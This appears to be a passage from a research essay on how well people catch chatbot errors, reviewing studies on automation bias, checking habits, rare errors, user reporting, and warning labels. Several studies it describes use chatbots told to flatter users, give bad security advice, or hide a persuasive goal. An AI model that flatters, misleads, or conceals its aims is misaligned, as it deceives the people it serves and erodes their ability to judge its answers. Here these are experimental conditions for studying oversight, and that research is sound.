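Chatbot errors could be easier to catch than errors in the cockpit because chatbot users can usually take as long as they like, while the students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge. But they could also be harder to catch, because the students had the correct readings on the same screen and chatbot users generally have to look for the evidence.

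### Effort and attitudes to AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people catch fewer errors when correcting them takes more work. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, basing the wrong ones on errors language models had made in the same task. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

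Some participants, chosen at random, had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 against 66 per cent). The extra work seems to have discouraged all objections, including careless ones. Neither group did very well, since a participant who rejected all seven figures without looking would have scored 57 per cent.

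Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. This was still true after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

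This is some evidence that people who distrust AI in general catch more of its errors. But the figures came from an unnamed "AI", so participants had little to go on except their general opinion. The experiment does not show whether someone who distrusts AI but trusts her own assistant would act on the distrust or the trust. The researchers also did not change anyone's attitude, so some other trait could explain both the scepticism and the accuracy.

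The sceptics' higher accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. They rejected more of the correct figures too, and this costs little when most figures are wrong. Imagine a sceptic who catches 75 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 25 per cent of correct ones, and an enthusiast who catches 60 per cent and rejects 15 per cent. The share of answers each judges correctly would be:

| | Sceptic | Enthusiast |
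|---|---|---|
| 4 answers in 7 are wrong | 75% | 71% |
| 1 answer in 20 is wrong | 75% | 84% |

The sceptic catches more errors in both cases. With the better AI, however, she wastes so much effort on correct answers that the enthusiast judges more accurately. Many people would not stay that suspicious for long.

### Looking for faults and not finding them

Chatbot users have to decide for themselves what to question, unlike participants in the emissions experiment, who had to judge every figure. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to find out whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. The participants had 551 conversations with it, mostly about topics related to their everyday use, and could flag anything that seemed wrong.

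Users often failed to find the problems they had expected. Afterwards they considered the chatbot more trustworthy, whether or not they had found any problems. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

Tolsdorf and colleagues conclude that ordinary users have good instincts about what might be wrong with chatbots but are poorly equipped to expose it. That is plausible, although users may also have failed to find a problem because it wasn't there. It is also unclear why more trusting users flagged less. They may have overlooked real problems, or sceptical users may have flagged harmless answers. In the emissions experiment, sceptics caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

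Many participants in the study described in University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* tested the chatbot with their own trick questions and concluded that it was reliable if it passed. Jan Tolsdorf, who led the early part of the study, says people's lack of an effective way to test chatbots is probably a particular problem for subtle harms such as implicit bias or social manipulation.

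Passing such a test is some evidence of reliability, but how much depends on how good the user is at recognising errors. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that her chatbot is wrong once in ten answers or once in a hundred. She asks it ten questions and notices nothing wrong. If she recognises every error, the probability of this is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 for the worse chatbot and 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 for the better one. The probability that she has the better one is then

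0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.35) = 72 per cent

If she recognises only one error in five, she will probably notice no errors in a session with either chatbot (0.82 and 0.98), so a clean session raises the probability that she is using the more reliable one only from 50 to about 55 per cent. A user who overestimates her ability to spot errors will therefore become too confident in the chatbot. This is one way a self-other gap could produce an own-assistant gap.

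It is harder to explain why trust rose among people who did find problems. They may have found fewer than they feared. The University of Maryland account suggests that a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations also reassured them, though none of these is good evidence that an answer is correct.

Some tasks leave users with almost nothing to check against. For *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to make and interpret charts, in 60 sessions. Participants had to check each chart, which was also the evidence for ChatGPT's interpretation of the data. Sometimes ChatGPT offered insights that the charts did not support, which a careful reader could notice. At other times it did not disclose an important choice, such as whether it had added up the figures or averaged them, which could make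 film genres rank quite differently by profit. A novice who does not know about such a choice has no reason to ask about it. Lee and colleagues report that participants did little to verify the results.

### What people say about checking

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and 81 per cent said that a chatbot had given them a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days. The other 19 per cent may have had no errors to notice. If a chatbot is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a person who asks it one question a day has about a one in five chance of a month without errors (0.95³⁰ = 0.21).

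Respondents were also fairly confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate:

| Confidence in judging accuracy | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely confident | 13.8% |
| Quite confident | 30.9% |
| Moderately confident | 34.5% |
| Somewhat confident | 16.2% |
| Not at all confident | 4.6% |

95.4 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat confident, though fewer than half were quite or extremely confident. Only 14 people said they always verified answers, and 39 said they never did.

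A confident user can reasonably check only some answers. Verifying every recipe would waste time, and 38.9 per cent of respondents said that important subjects prompted them to double-check. But on a five-point scale, average agreement with the statement "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false" was 3.12, just above the midpoint. People who follow that rule will accept errors that look right, because they check only the answers they already suspect.

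Some people may also think that the chatbot has already checked its answer. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that if a chatbot told her it was very confident, she would take this to mean "you double-checked, you verified" and would see no need to check the answer herself. She was treating the chatbot like a colleague who shares responsibility for the work, much as Skitka suggested people do with cockpit computers.

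These are all self-reports, and a better test is to compare what people say with what they do. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, had 60 Chinese master's students of translation edit two translations of the same English text, one by GPT-4 and one by a professional translator. Another professional had judged the two broadly comparable in quality. Half the students saw the correct labels, and the other half saw the labels swapped, so that the human translation appeared to be the AI's.

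Afterwards, 93.3 per cent of the students agreed that they checked a text more carefully when they believed it came from AI. On average they had indeed made more changes to the text labelled as AI:

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of revisions | 7.48 | 6.35 |
| Students who made 10 or more revisions | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Students who made 3 or fewer revisions | 3.3% | 11.7% |

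Each label was on the AI's text for half the students and on the human's text for the other half, so the difference is due to the label. Students who claimed to be more vigilant did not make reliably more revisions (r = .25, p = .056). That result is hard to interpret because nearly all the students gave much the same answer about their vigilance. They also filled in the questionnaire after editing, so those who had made many changes may have described themselves as careful for that reason.

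Cao and Zhou counted how many changes the students made, not how many errors they caught. The students edited the professional's work more heavily when they thought a machine had written it, and some of those changes may have been unnecessary. The study shows that people can become more vigilant when a text is labeled "AI translation", but not that they stay vigilant with an assistant they use every day and may no longer think of suspiciously as "AI".

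### Doctors given wrong advice

Experts should be better than most users at recognising errors in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

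A second study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from a system built on Llama-4 Scout and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong advice came from the system itself.

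| Study and model | Condition | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trial in Pakistan, GPT-4o | Unaltered advice | 9.5% |
| Trial in Pakistan, GPT-4o | Errors planted in half the cases | 23.9% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout | Before seeing the advice | 29.2% |
| Chanda and colleagues, Llama-4 Scout | After seeing the advice | 17.4% |

The figures for Pakistan are for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis. Only half the cases in the second group contained errors, so the average understates the effect of the errors. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the three unaltered cases, they were right on 61.7 per cent of the altered ones (2 × 76.1 − 90.5) and wrong on about 38 per cent, four times the error rate of physicians who saw the unaltered advice.

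However, the trial had no group without AI. Physicians who ignored the chatbot might also have done worse than those who received good advice, because they had no help. The difference between the groups therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the published results do not separate the two.

The dermatology study has a baseline, because it recorded the physicians' answers before they saw the system's. After seeing the system's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so they gained overall. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the system's was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (65 per cent), so in most of these cases the physician was not simply deferring to the system.

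Physicians were more likely to abandon their own right answer when the sources seemed to support the chatbot's wrong one. Chanda and colleagues had asked them to judge this support separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the influence could have run the other way, since a physician already persuaded by the answer might have read the sources more generously. But the difference is large, and it suggests that reading the sources does not always protect people from errors. A source can be relevant and accurate without justifying the chatbot's conclusion.

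Studies of other kinds of AI have had both more and less worrying results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

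*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which AI advice led specialists, in 67 of 560 assessments, to change their judgement of whether a measurement was above or below a 25 per cent threshold. They corrected a wrong judgement 29 times but replaced a right one with a wrong one 38 times.

By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting its errors. A real system may err mostly on cases that doctors also find difficult. If so, doctors who adopt its errors would often have been wrong anyway. Planted errors can fall on easy cases, where adopting them is more likely to replace a correct answer.

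There are other reasons to think experiments can exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Five of the others used online workers with no stake in the outcome, who may have wanted to finish quickly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic chatbots comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. A doctor reading a written case can't question or examine the patient, either of which might reveal that the advice is wrong.

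One trial in working clinics did look for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors did not simply adopt its assessments. The trial does not show that they would have caught a serious error, because it compared the notes as a whole rather than how doctors responded to right and wrong advice.

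### Plausible errors and rare ones

People catch an error when it conflicts with something they know or can see. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82 per cent of errors in which the figure was wrong, for example because two digits were swapped. They caught about 77 per cent of errors in which the figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. These rules were at the bottom of every screen, but participants did not apply them correctly.

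Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a small study of security advice, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They asked 15 people to set up a Windows computer with help from a chatbot based on Llama 3.2. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

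Participants were most suspicious when the chatbot told them to turn off the screen lock or not to bother with encryption, because this contradicted what they knew. They generally believed its advice to run several antivirus programs at once, although this is bad practice. The chatbot's explanation, that one program might catch what another missed, fitted their own beliefs. Participants had no internet access and so could not check the advice, but users who find an explanation convincing have little reason to check it anyway.

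As chatbots improve, the errors that remain may be harder to see, because developers can more easily find and remove the obvious ones. Suppose a chatbot makes ten errors in 100 answers, eight of them simple slips and two conceptual. With the catch rates from the emissions experiment, users would catch

8 × 0.82 + 2 × 0.31 = 7.2 errors

or 72 per cent. If a new version makes only one slip but still makes both conceptual errors, they would catch

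1 × 0.82 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.4 errors

out of three, or 48 per cent. Users would have become worse at catching the chatbot's errors without any change in their ability or effort. They would still be better off, because the number of uncaught errors would fall from 2.8 to 1.6 per 100 answers. The problem is that people who remember catching most of the old version's errors may expect to do the same with the new one.

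Errors could also be harder to catch when they are rare, because fewer of a user's suspicions turn out to be justified. Suppose a user suspects 80 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If one answer in five is wrong, two thirds of her suspicions are justified. If one in a hundred is wrong, only about one in thirteen is. She would then spend most of her checking time confirming that the chatbot was right, and might reasonably stop checking.

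The experiments give only limited support to this second argument. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see three correct or three wrong figures at the start, which made no clear difference to how many errors they caught later. Three figures may be too few to change anyone's habits, especially compared with months of using the same assistant. In other studies, radiologists did badly although almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, while an AI that was wrong about 2 per cent of the time did lung pathologists little harm. Those studies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of how rare the errors were.

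It is also unclear whether fluent writing makes chatbots more misleading than older systems. A cockpit alert gives an instruction, whereas a chatbot can also give reasons, cite sources and answer the user's objection. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A direct test would present the same wrong answer in a bare form and a fluent one, then compare how many people accept each.

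## How misplaced confidence turns into uncaught errors

A user who trusts her assistant too much may skip a check worth making. Whether she checks should depend on how likely she thinks an error is, how much it would harm her, and how much work it takes to find. The model below combines these factors, using numbers invented for illustration.

### When a check is worth making

Let p be the chance, in the user's opinion, that an answer is wrong. Let d be the chance that a check finds the error, L the time she loses if she acts on it, and c the time the check takes. On average, checking saves time if

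p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes a user 3 minutes and finds 60 per cent of errors, and each uncaught error wastes an hour of her time. She thinks AI in general is wrong 20 per cent of the time and her own assistant 4 per cent, but her assistant is actually wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| Error rate | Expected saving from a check | Worth 3 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, her estimate for AI in general | 7.2 minutes | Yes |
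| 4%, her estimate for her own assistant | 1.44 minutes | No |
| 10%, the true rate for her assistant | 3.6 minutes | Yes |

Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong. Checking all 1,000 would take 3,000 minutes, catch 60 errors and save 3,600 minutes, a net gain of ten hours. If she goes by her estimate for her own assistant, she checks nothing and misses all 100 errors. Her estimate for AI in general is too pessimistic about her assistant, but it would have led her to check, which is the right decision. It doesn't help her if she ignores it when she reads an answer.

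She might also combine the two estimates. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 3 ÷ (0.6 × 60), or 8.3 per cent. If she gives a weight of w to her estimate for her own assistant and 1 − w to her estimate for AI in general, she expects an error rate of 4w + 20(1 − w) per cent, which is above 8.3 when w is below about 0.73. She would therefore check if her estimate for AI in general had a little over a quarter of the weight. Nobody knows how much weight real users give to that estimate.

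Errors can also go uncaught when the user's confidence is justified. If her assistant really were wrong only 4 per cent of the time, checking 1,000 answers would take 3,000 minutes and save 1,440, so she would be right not to check, even though she would miss 40 errors.

A self-other gap could make a user check less or more. Suppose she correctly puts the error rate at 10 per cent but thinks she would notice half the errors by reading. She would then give an answer that looks fine a 5.3 per cent chance of being wrong (0.05 ÷ 0.95), so a check would seem to save only 1.9 minutes. If she really notices one error in ten, the chance is 9.1 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.99) and the check would save 3.3 minutes. She therefore skips a check worth making, even though she has the error rate right. If she overestimates d instead, she will check more.

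Users can also badly misjudge how much time a chatbot saves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on simple tasks such as adding two numbers. People expected a chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier tasks, people took about 70 seconds with the chatbot and 60 without it, and checking the answer would have taken even longer. The studies did not measure checking, but someone who uses a chatbot to save time may be reluctant to spend more time checking its answers. One American surveyed by Kelley and colleagues explained not checking by saying "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

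### Whether trust reduces checking

If people follow anything like this rule, those who think a system is reliable will tend to check it less. Experiments on older kinds of automation support this. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2008 experiment in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them.

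Trattner's own contribution is a formal model, which he explores with simulations. In one part of it, a person starts with an estimate r of the assistant's reliability, which counts as much as k observed answers. After n answers, of which m proved right, the new estimate is

(k × r + m) ÷ (k + n)

In Trattner's model, people learn after every answer whether it was right, but chatbot users count only the errors they notice. Suppose a user correctly estimates at first that the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, with k = 20. If she notices no errors in the next 30 answers, her estimate rises to (18 + 30) ÷ 50, or 96 per cent. She now expects errors in only 4 per cent of answers and stops checking, although the assistant still makes them in 10 per cent. If she notices only one error in five, she sees an error in 2 per cent of answers, so the chance that she notices none in 30 answers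 is 0.98³⁰, or 55 per cent.

In the closest test with a chatbot, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two people opened non-AI websites for all six questions, and 63 never opened any.

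People who trusted chatbots more checked much less. For each standard deviation of extra trust, the estimated odds of opening such a website were about 93 per cent lower. That figure compares people who are otherwise alike, and participants differed enormously in how much they checked. A standard approximation puts the difference averaged over the whole group closer to a halving of the odds.

However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task. Participants who checked could discover the chatbot was often wrong, so checking may have lowered their trust. The researchers also asked about trust in chatbots in general. If that trust does affect checking, distrust of AI in general may be more useful than the example above suggests. But the chatbot was unfamiliar, so this may not hold for an assistant people use every day.

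Participants were more likely to open a website to check the chatbot's answer when they thought the question was hard for it, as the rule predicts. But they were no more likely to check when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured both clicks and evaluation time in an experiment with 4,927 Americans. Participants who had more trust in AI search results clicked on them more but spent less time evaluating them. A click can therefore be a sign of trust, and a study that counted only clicks could mistake trusting users for careful ones.

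Most research does not examine whether people who doubt an answer go on to check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, all of which examined whether people relied on the AI's answers. The review classified two as also examining scepticism and six as also examining checking, but none as examining both. Even the emissions experiment, in which people with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures, did not test whether they had looked at the figures less carefully.

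So there is experimental evidence from older automation, and correlational evidence from chatbots, that trust reduces checking. That an own-assistant gap reduces checking is still an assumption, and so is any effect of a self-other gap. To test the first assumption, researchers could ask users for both error rates, record how often they check, and fit

checking = a + b₁ × (own assistant's error rate) + b₂ × (general error rate)

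If people act on their opinion of their own assistant, b₁ should be positive and b₂ close to zero. If b₂ is also clearly positive, distrust of AI in general does some good.

### How often people check

Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer, 75 per cent said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13 per cent who said they always did. Records of actual behaviour suggest that people check much less often.

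For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that appears above the search results and cites sources. People clicked on a cited source in about 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in another 8 per cent, and some of those clicks may have been checks too. (The researchers collected the result pages in April, so some summaries may have differed from what people saw.)

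Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. All had several exchanges, so the sample leaves out quick questions. Another AI model classified what the users did.

| What users did | How often |
|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary | about 1% of visits |
| Checked facts in a conversation with Claude | 8.7% of conversations |
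| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% of conversations |
| Identified context that Claude might be missing | 20.3% of conversations |

Users checked facts in 5.5 per cent of conversations where Claude produced something such as a document or a piece of code, compared with 9.2 per cent of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that users may see less need to question work that looks finished, but also that they may test it elsewhere, for example by running the code. The conversations would not show such tests, or a user looking something up in a book.

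These records don't necessarily contradict what people say, since someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say she checks "sometimes". They also include many answers that hardly need checking. The model depends on the share of wrong answers that people check, but the records don't separate wrong answers from right ones. The participants in Yazan's experiment checked far more, probably because the questions were hard and a search button was next to the chatbot. The rate evidently varies too much between situations for a single figure to represent it.

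### What a check finds

Checking doesn't help much if people look in the wrong place. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more ordinary websites were no more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. Those who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but the link was clear only for questions the first chatbot had answered correctly. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources were confusing, so checks may work better on ordinary questions. Still, d can be far below the 60 per cent in the example.

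*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in programming. Thirty-six people worked with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes programs by itself. Its code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made automated tests fail, and sometimes had a defect that the tests did not reveal. Participants readily recognised the failures they could see, but often missed the hidden defects while remaining very confident.

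Some of them ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A record of their activity would have shown them all as checking. They had spent the time c with little chance of finding anything, and may have come away more confident than if they had not checked at all.

### When errors are rare

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for something in an image. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets that appear in a tenth of images or fewer.

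Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal screening, where cancer was rare, than in the single session, where half the cases had cancer.

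Knowing how rare the targets are does not prevent the effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When the researchers told them, correctly, that 10 per cent of the images showed such cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them. Treating doubtful cells as harmless is partly sensible, because they are more likely to be harmless when cancer is rare. But it is a poor policy when a miss does much more damage than a false alarm.

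Experimental evidence also suggests that expectations matter. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added displays that contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. A later experiment suggested that the added displays helped because they made targets seem more common, and not because of the feedback alone. The benefit was largely limited to targets like those in the added displays.

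A chatbot user who rarely sees an error may likewise become worse at finding one. This is a guess, because a false statement doesn't stand out from a page as a letter does, and a user can look it up. If it is right, rarity makes checking less worthwhile both because there are fewer errors to find and because the user is less likely to find each one. In the example, suppose d falls from 60 to 40 per cent because errors are rare. Checking would then be worthwhile only if more than 12.5 per cent of answers were wrong, up from 8.3. At the true rate of 10 per cent, the user would be right not to check.

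### One user's error and everyone's error

A user who catches an error protects herself, but the provider can fix it for others only if it finds out. Suppose that users check 30 per cent of wrong answers, find the error in 60 per cent of those, and report 10 per cent of the errors they find. Then

caught by the user: 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 per cent

reported to the provider: 0.18 × 0.1 = 1.8 per cent

The 10 per cent may be roughly right. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed how 372 Google developers used a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 0.6 per cent of its responses, although about 7 per cent of their messages to it sounded dissatisfied. Even if every rating had been a complaint about one of those responses, they would have reported only about one in twelve. (Dissatisfaction is a rough stand-in for finding an error, because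 people can dislike a correct answer.)

For an error that affects only one user, such as a misreading of her lease, the 18 per cent is what matters. She has an 82 per cent chance of missing it, and no one else will come across it. But if a chatbot gives the same wrong dose for a common medicine to 200 people, and each independently has a 1.8 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

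0.982²⁰⁰ = 2.6 per cent

The provider would very probably hear of the error, although on average 164 of the 200 users would have missed it. User oversight can therefore work quite well for alerting providers to repeated errors, even though it protects few of the users who encounter them. But whether the provider is alerted depends heavily on how often people check. If they checked only 9 per cent of wrong answers, the chance that nobody reported the error would be 34 per cent.

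The calculation also assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that no user can detect 40 per cent of errors, and that anyone who checks finds the rest. Users still find 60 per cent of the errors they check, on average, and each user still catches 18 per cent of all errors. But the chance that an error goes unreported is now very different:

| | Caught by each user | Reported by none of 200 users |
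|---|---|---|
| A check finds any error 60% of the time | 18% | 2.6% |
| A check always finds 60% of errors and never the rest | 18% | 40% |

In the second case, adding more users hardly helps, because they all miss the same errors. Similarly, Epping and colleagues found that when cancerous cells were rare, the majority verdict of seven students missed even more of them than a single student did. If each person has less than an even chance of spotting a cancerous cell, most of the group will usually miss it. A provider is in a better position because it needs only one report, not a majority, but somebody still has to be able to find the error.

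Real errors probably fall between the two cases. If users who checked caught errors at the rates found in the emissions experiment (82 per cent for simple wrong figures, 31 per cent for conceptual errors), and the other numbers stayed the same, the chance that none of 200 users would report the error would be less than 1 per cent for a simple error and about 15 per cent for a conceptual one.

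## Whether warnings, labels and training help users catch errors

Users would catch more errors if they had a more accurate view of AI, checked its answers more often, or were better at finding faults. Warning labels are mainly meant to change users' view of AI. Alerts about particular answers are meant to get users to check them, and lessons are partly meant to make users better at finding faults. Many experiments measure only whether opinions of the AI changed, so they don't show whether anyone caught more errors.

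Making users warier is also different from making them better judges, since someone who rejected every answer would catch every error. A simple measure that allows for this is

discernment = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose a user accepts 90 per cent of a chatbot's right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If a warning lowers these figures to 80 and 50 per cent, she catches more errors but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because she has become equally more suspicious of both.

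### Warnings about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. As in Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiments on sycophancy, the chatbot was GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's behaviour as justified.

One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The plainest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

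| Difference from no label, in standard deviations | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's ethics | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
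| Perceived quality of its answers | under 0.08 either way | not significant | −0.14 |
| How right the person felt | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The AI label had no measurable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but did not reliably change how right they felt they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

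The title is somewhat stronger than these figures justify. The warnings' estimated effect on how right people felt (−0.08 and −0.09) was almost as large as their effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11). The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and their data are compatible with an effect of up to 0.20 on how right people felt, so a small benefit remains possible.

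Any such benefit would be small compared with the influence of flattery. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale. In Cheng's earlier experiment, the difference between a flattering and a critical chatbot was 1.04 points. Ibrahim and colleagues did not include a non-flattering chatbot, so their experiment can't show how much of flattery's influence remained despite the warnings.

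They suggest three explanations for the weak effect on behaviour but did not test them. People may accept that chatbots flatter users but doubt that this applies to them, which would be a third-person effect. Flattery may also influence people by making them feel understood and cared for, and the warnings did not change those feelings. Or a warning may make people think they understand the system, and so rely on it more.

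The measurements fit the explanation that flattery works mainly through feelings, but people who thought the warning was meant for others would presumably have kept feeling understood too. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by showing users that their own chatbot had taken their side in every reply. If people ignored the general warning because they thought it was about others, this should affect them more than the warning did. It should make little difference if the explanation about feelings is right.

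The word "may" could also have weakened the warning. Someone who believes she was right in a quarrel can accept that the chatbot sometimes flatters people and still think it had good reason to agree with her this time.

### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a label disclosing this on 1,500 British adults, who talked with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 with it. Participants could hardly have learned anything new from the label, since 98 to 99 per cent of them in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

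A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position to argue for, the method to use, and an order to conceal its goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. These participants argued back more and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they had not simply lost interest. The experiment does not show which part of the disclosure mattered.

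*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a warning of political bias also reduced persuasion. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that academic economists generally reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation.

Beforehand, some participants read a general notice that AI systems can be biased. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, and details of his political donations or statements.

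| Warning | Fall in agreement with the misconception, 0 to 4 | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | — |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 points | 23% |
| The same, with photograph and details | 0.86 points | 28% |

Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general notice did, seemingly because they described a bias against the reader's own side. The disclosure of the chatbot's instructions was similarly specific, because participants learned what their chatbot would try to do. In both cases, they also knew which way the chatbot would try to persuade them.

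The sycophancy warning also indicated the direction of the chatbot's bias, but acting on it was probably less pleasant. People can resist a chatbot that argues for a policy just by keeping the opinion they have, whereas resisting one that takes their side in a quarrel means considering an apology. This is a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it by replacing "may agree" in the warning with the chatbot's actual instruction to treat the user as justified. If the new warning also failed, vagueness would be a less likely explanation, and people's reluctance to admit fault a more likely one.

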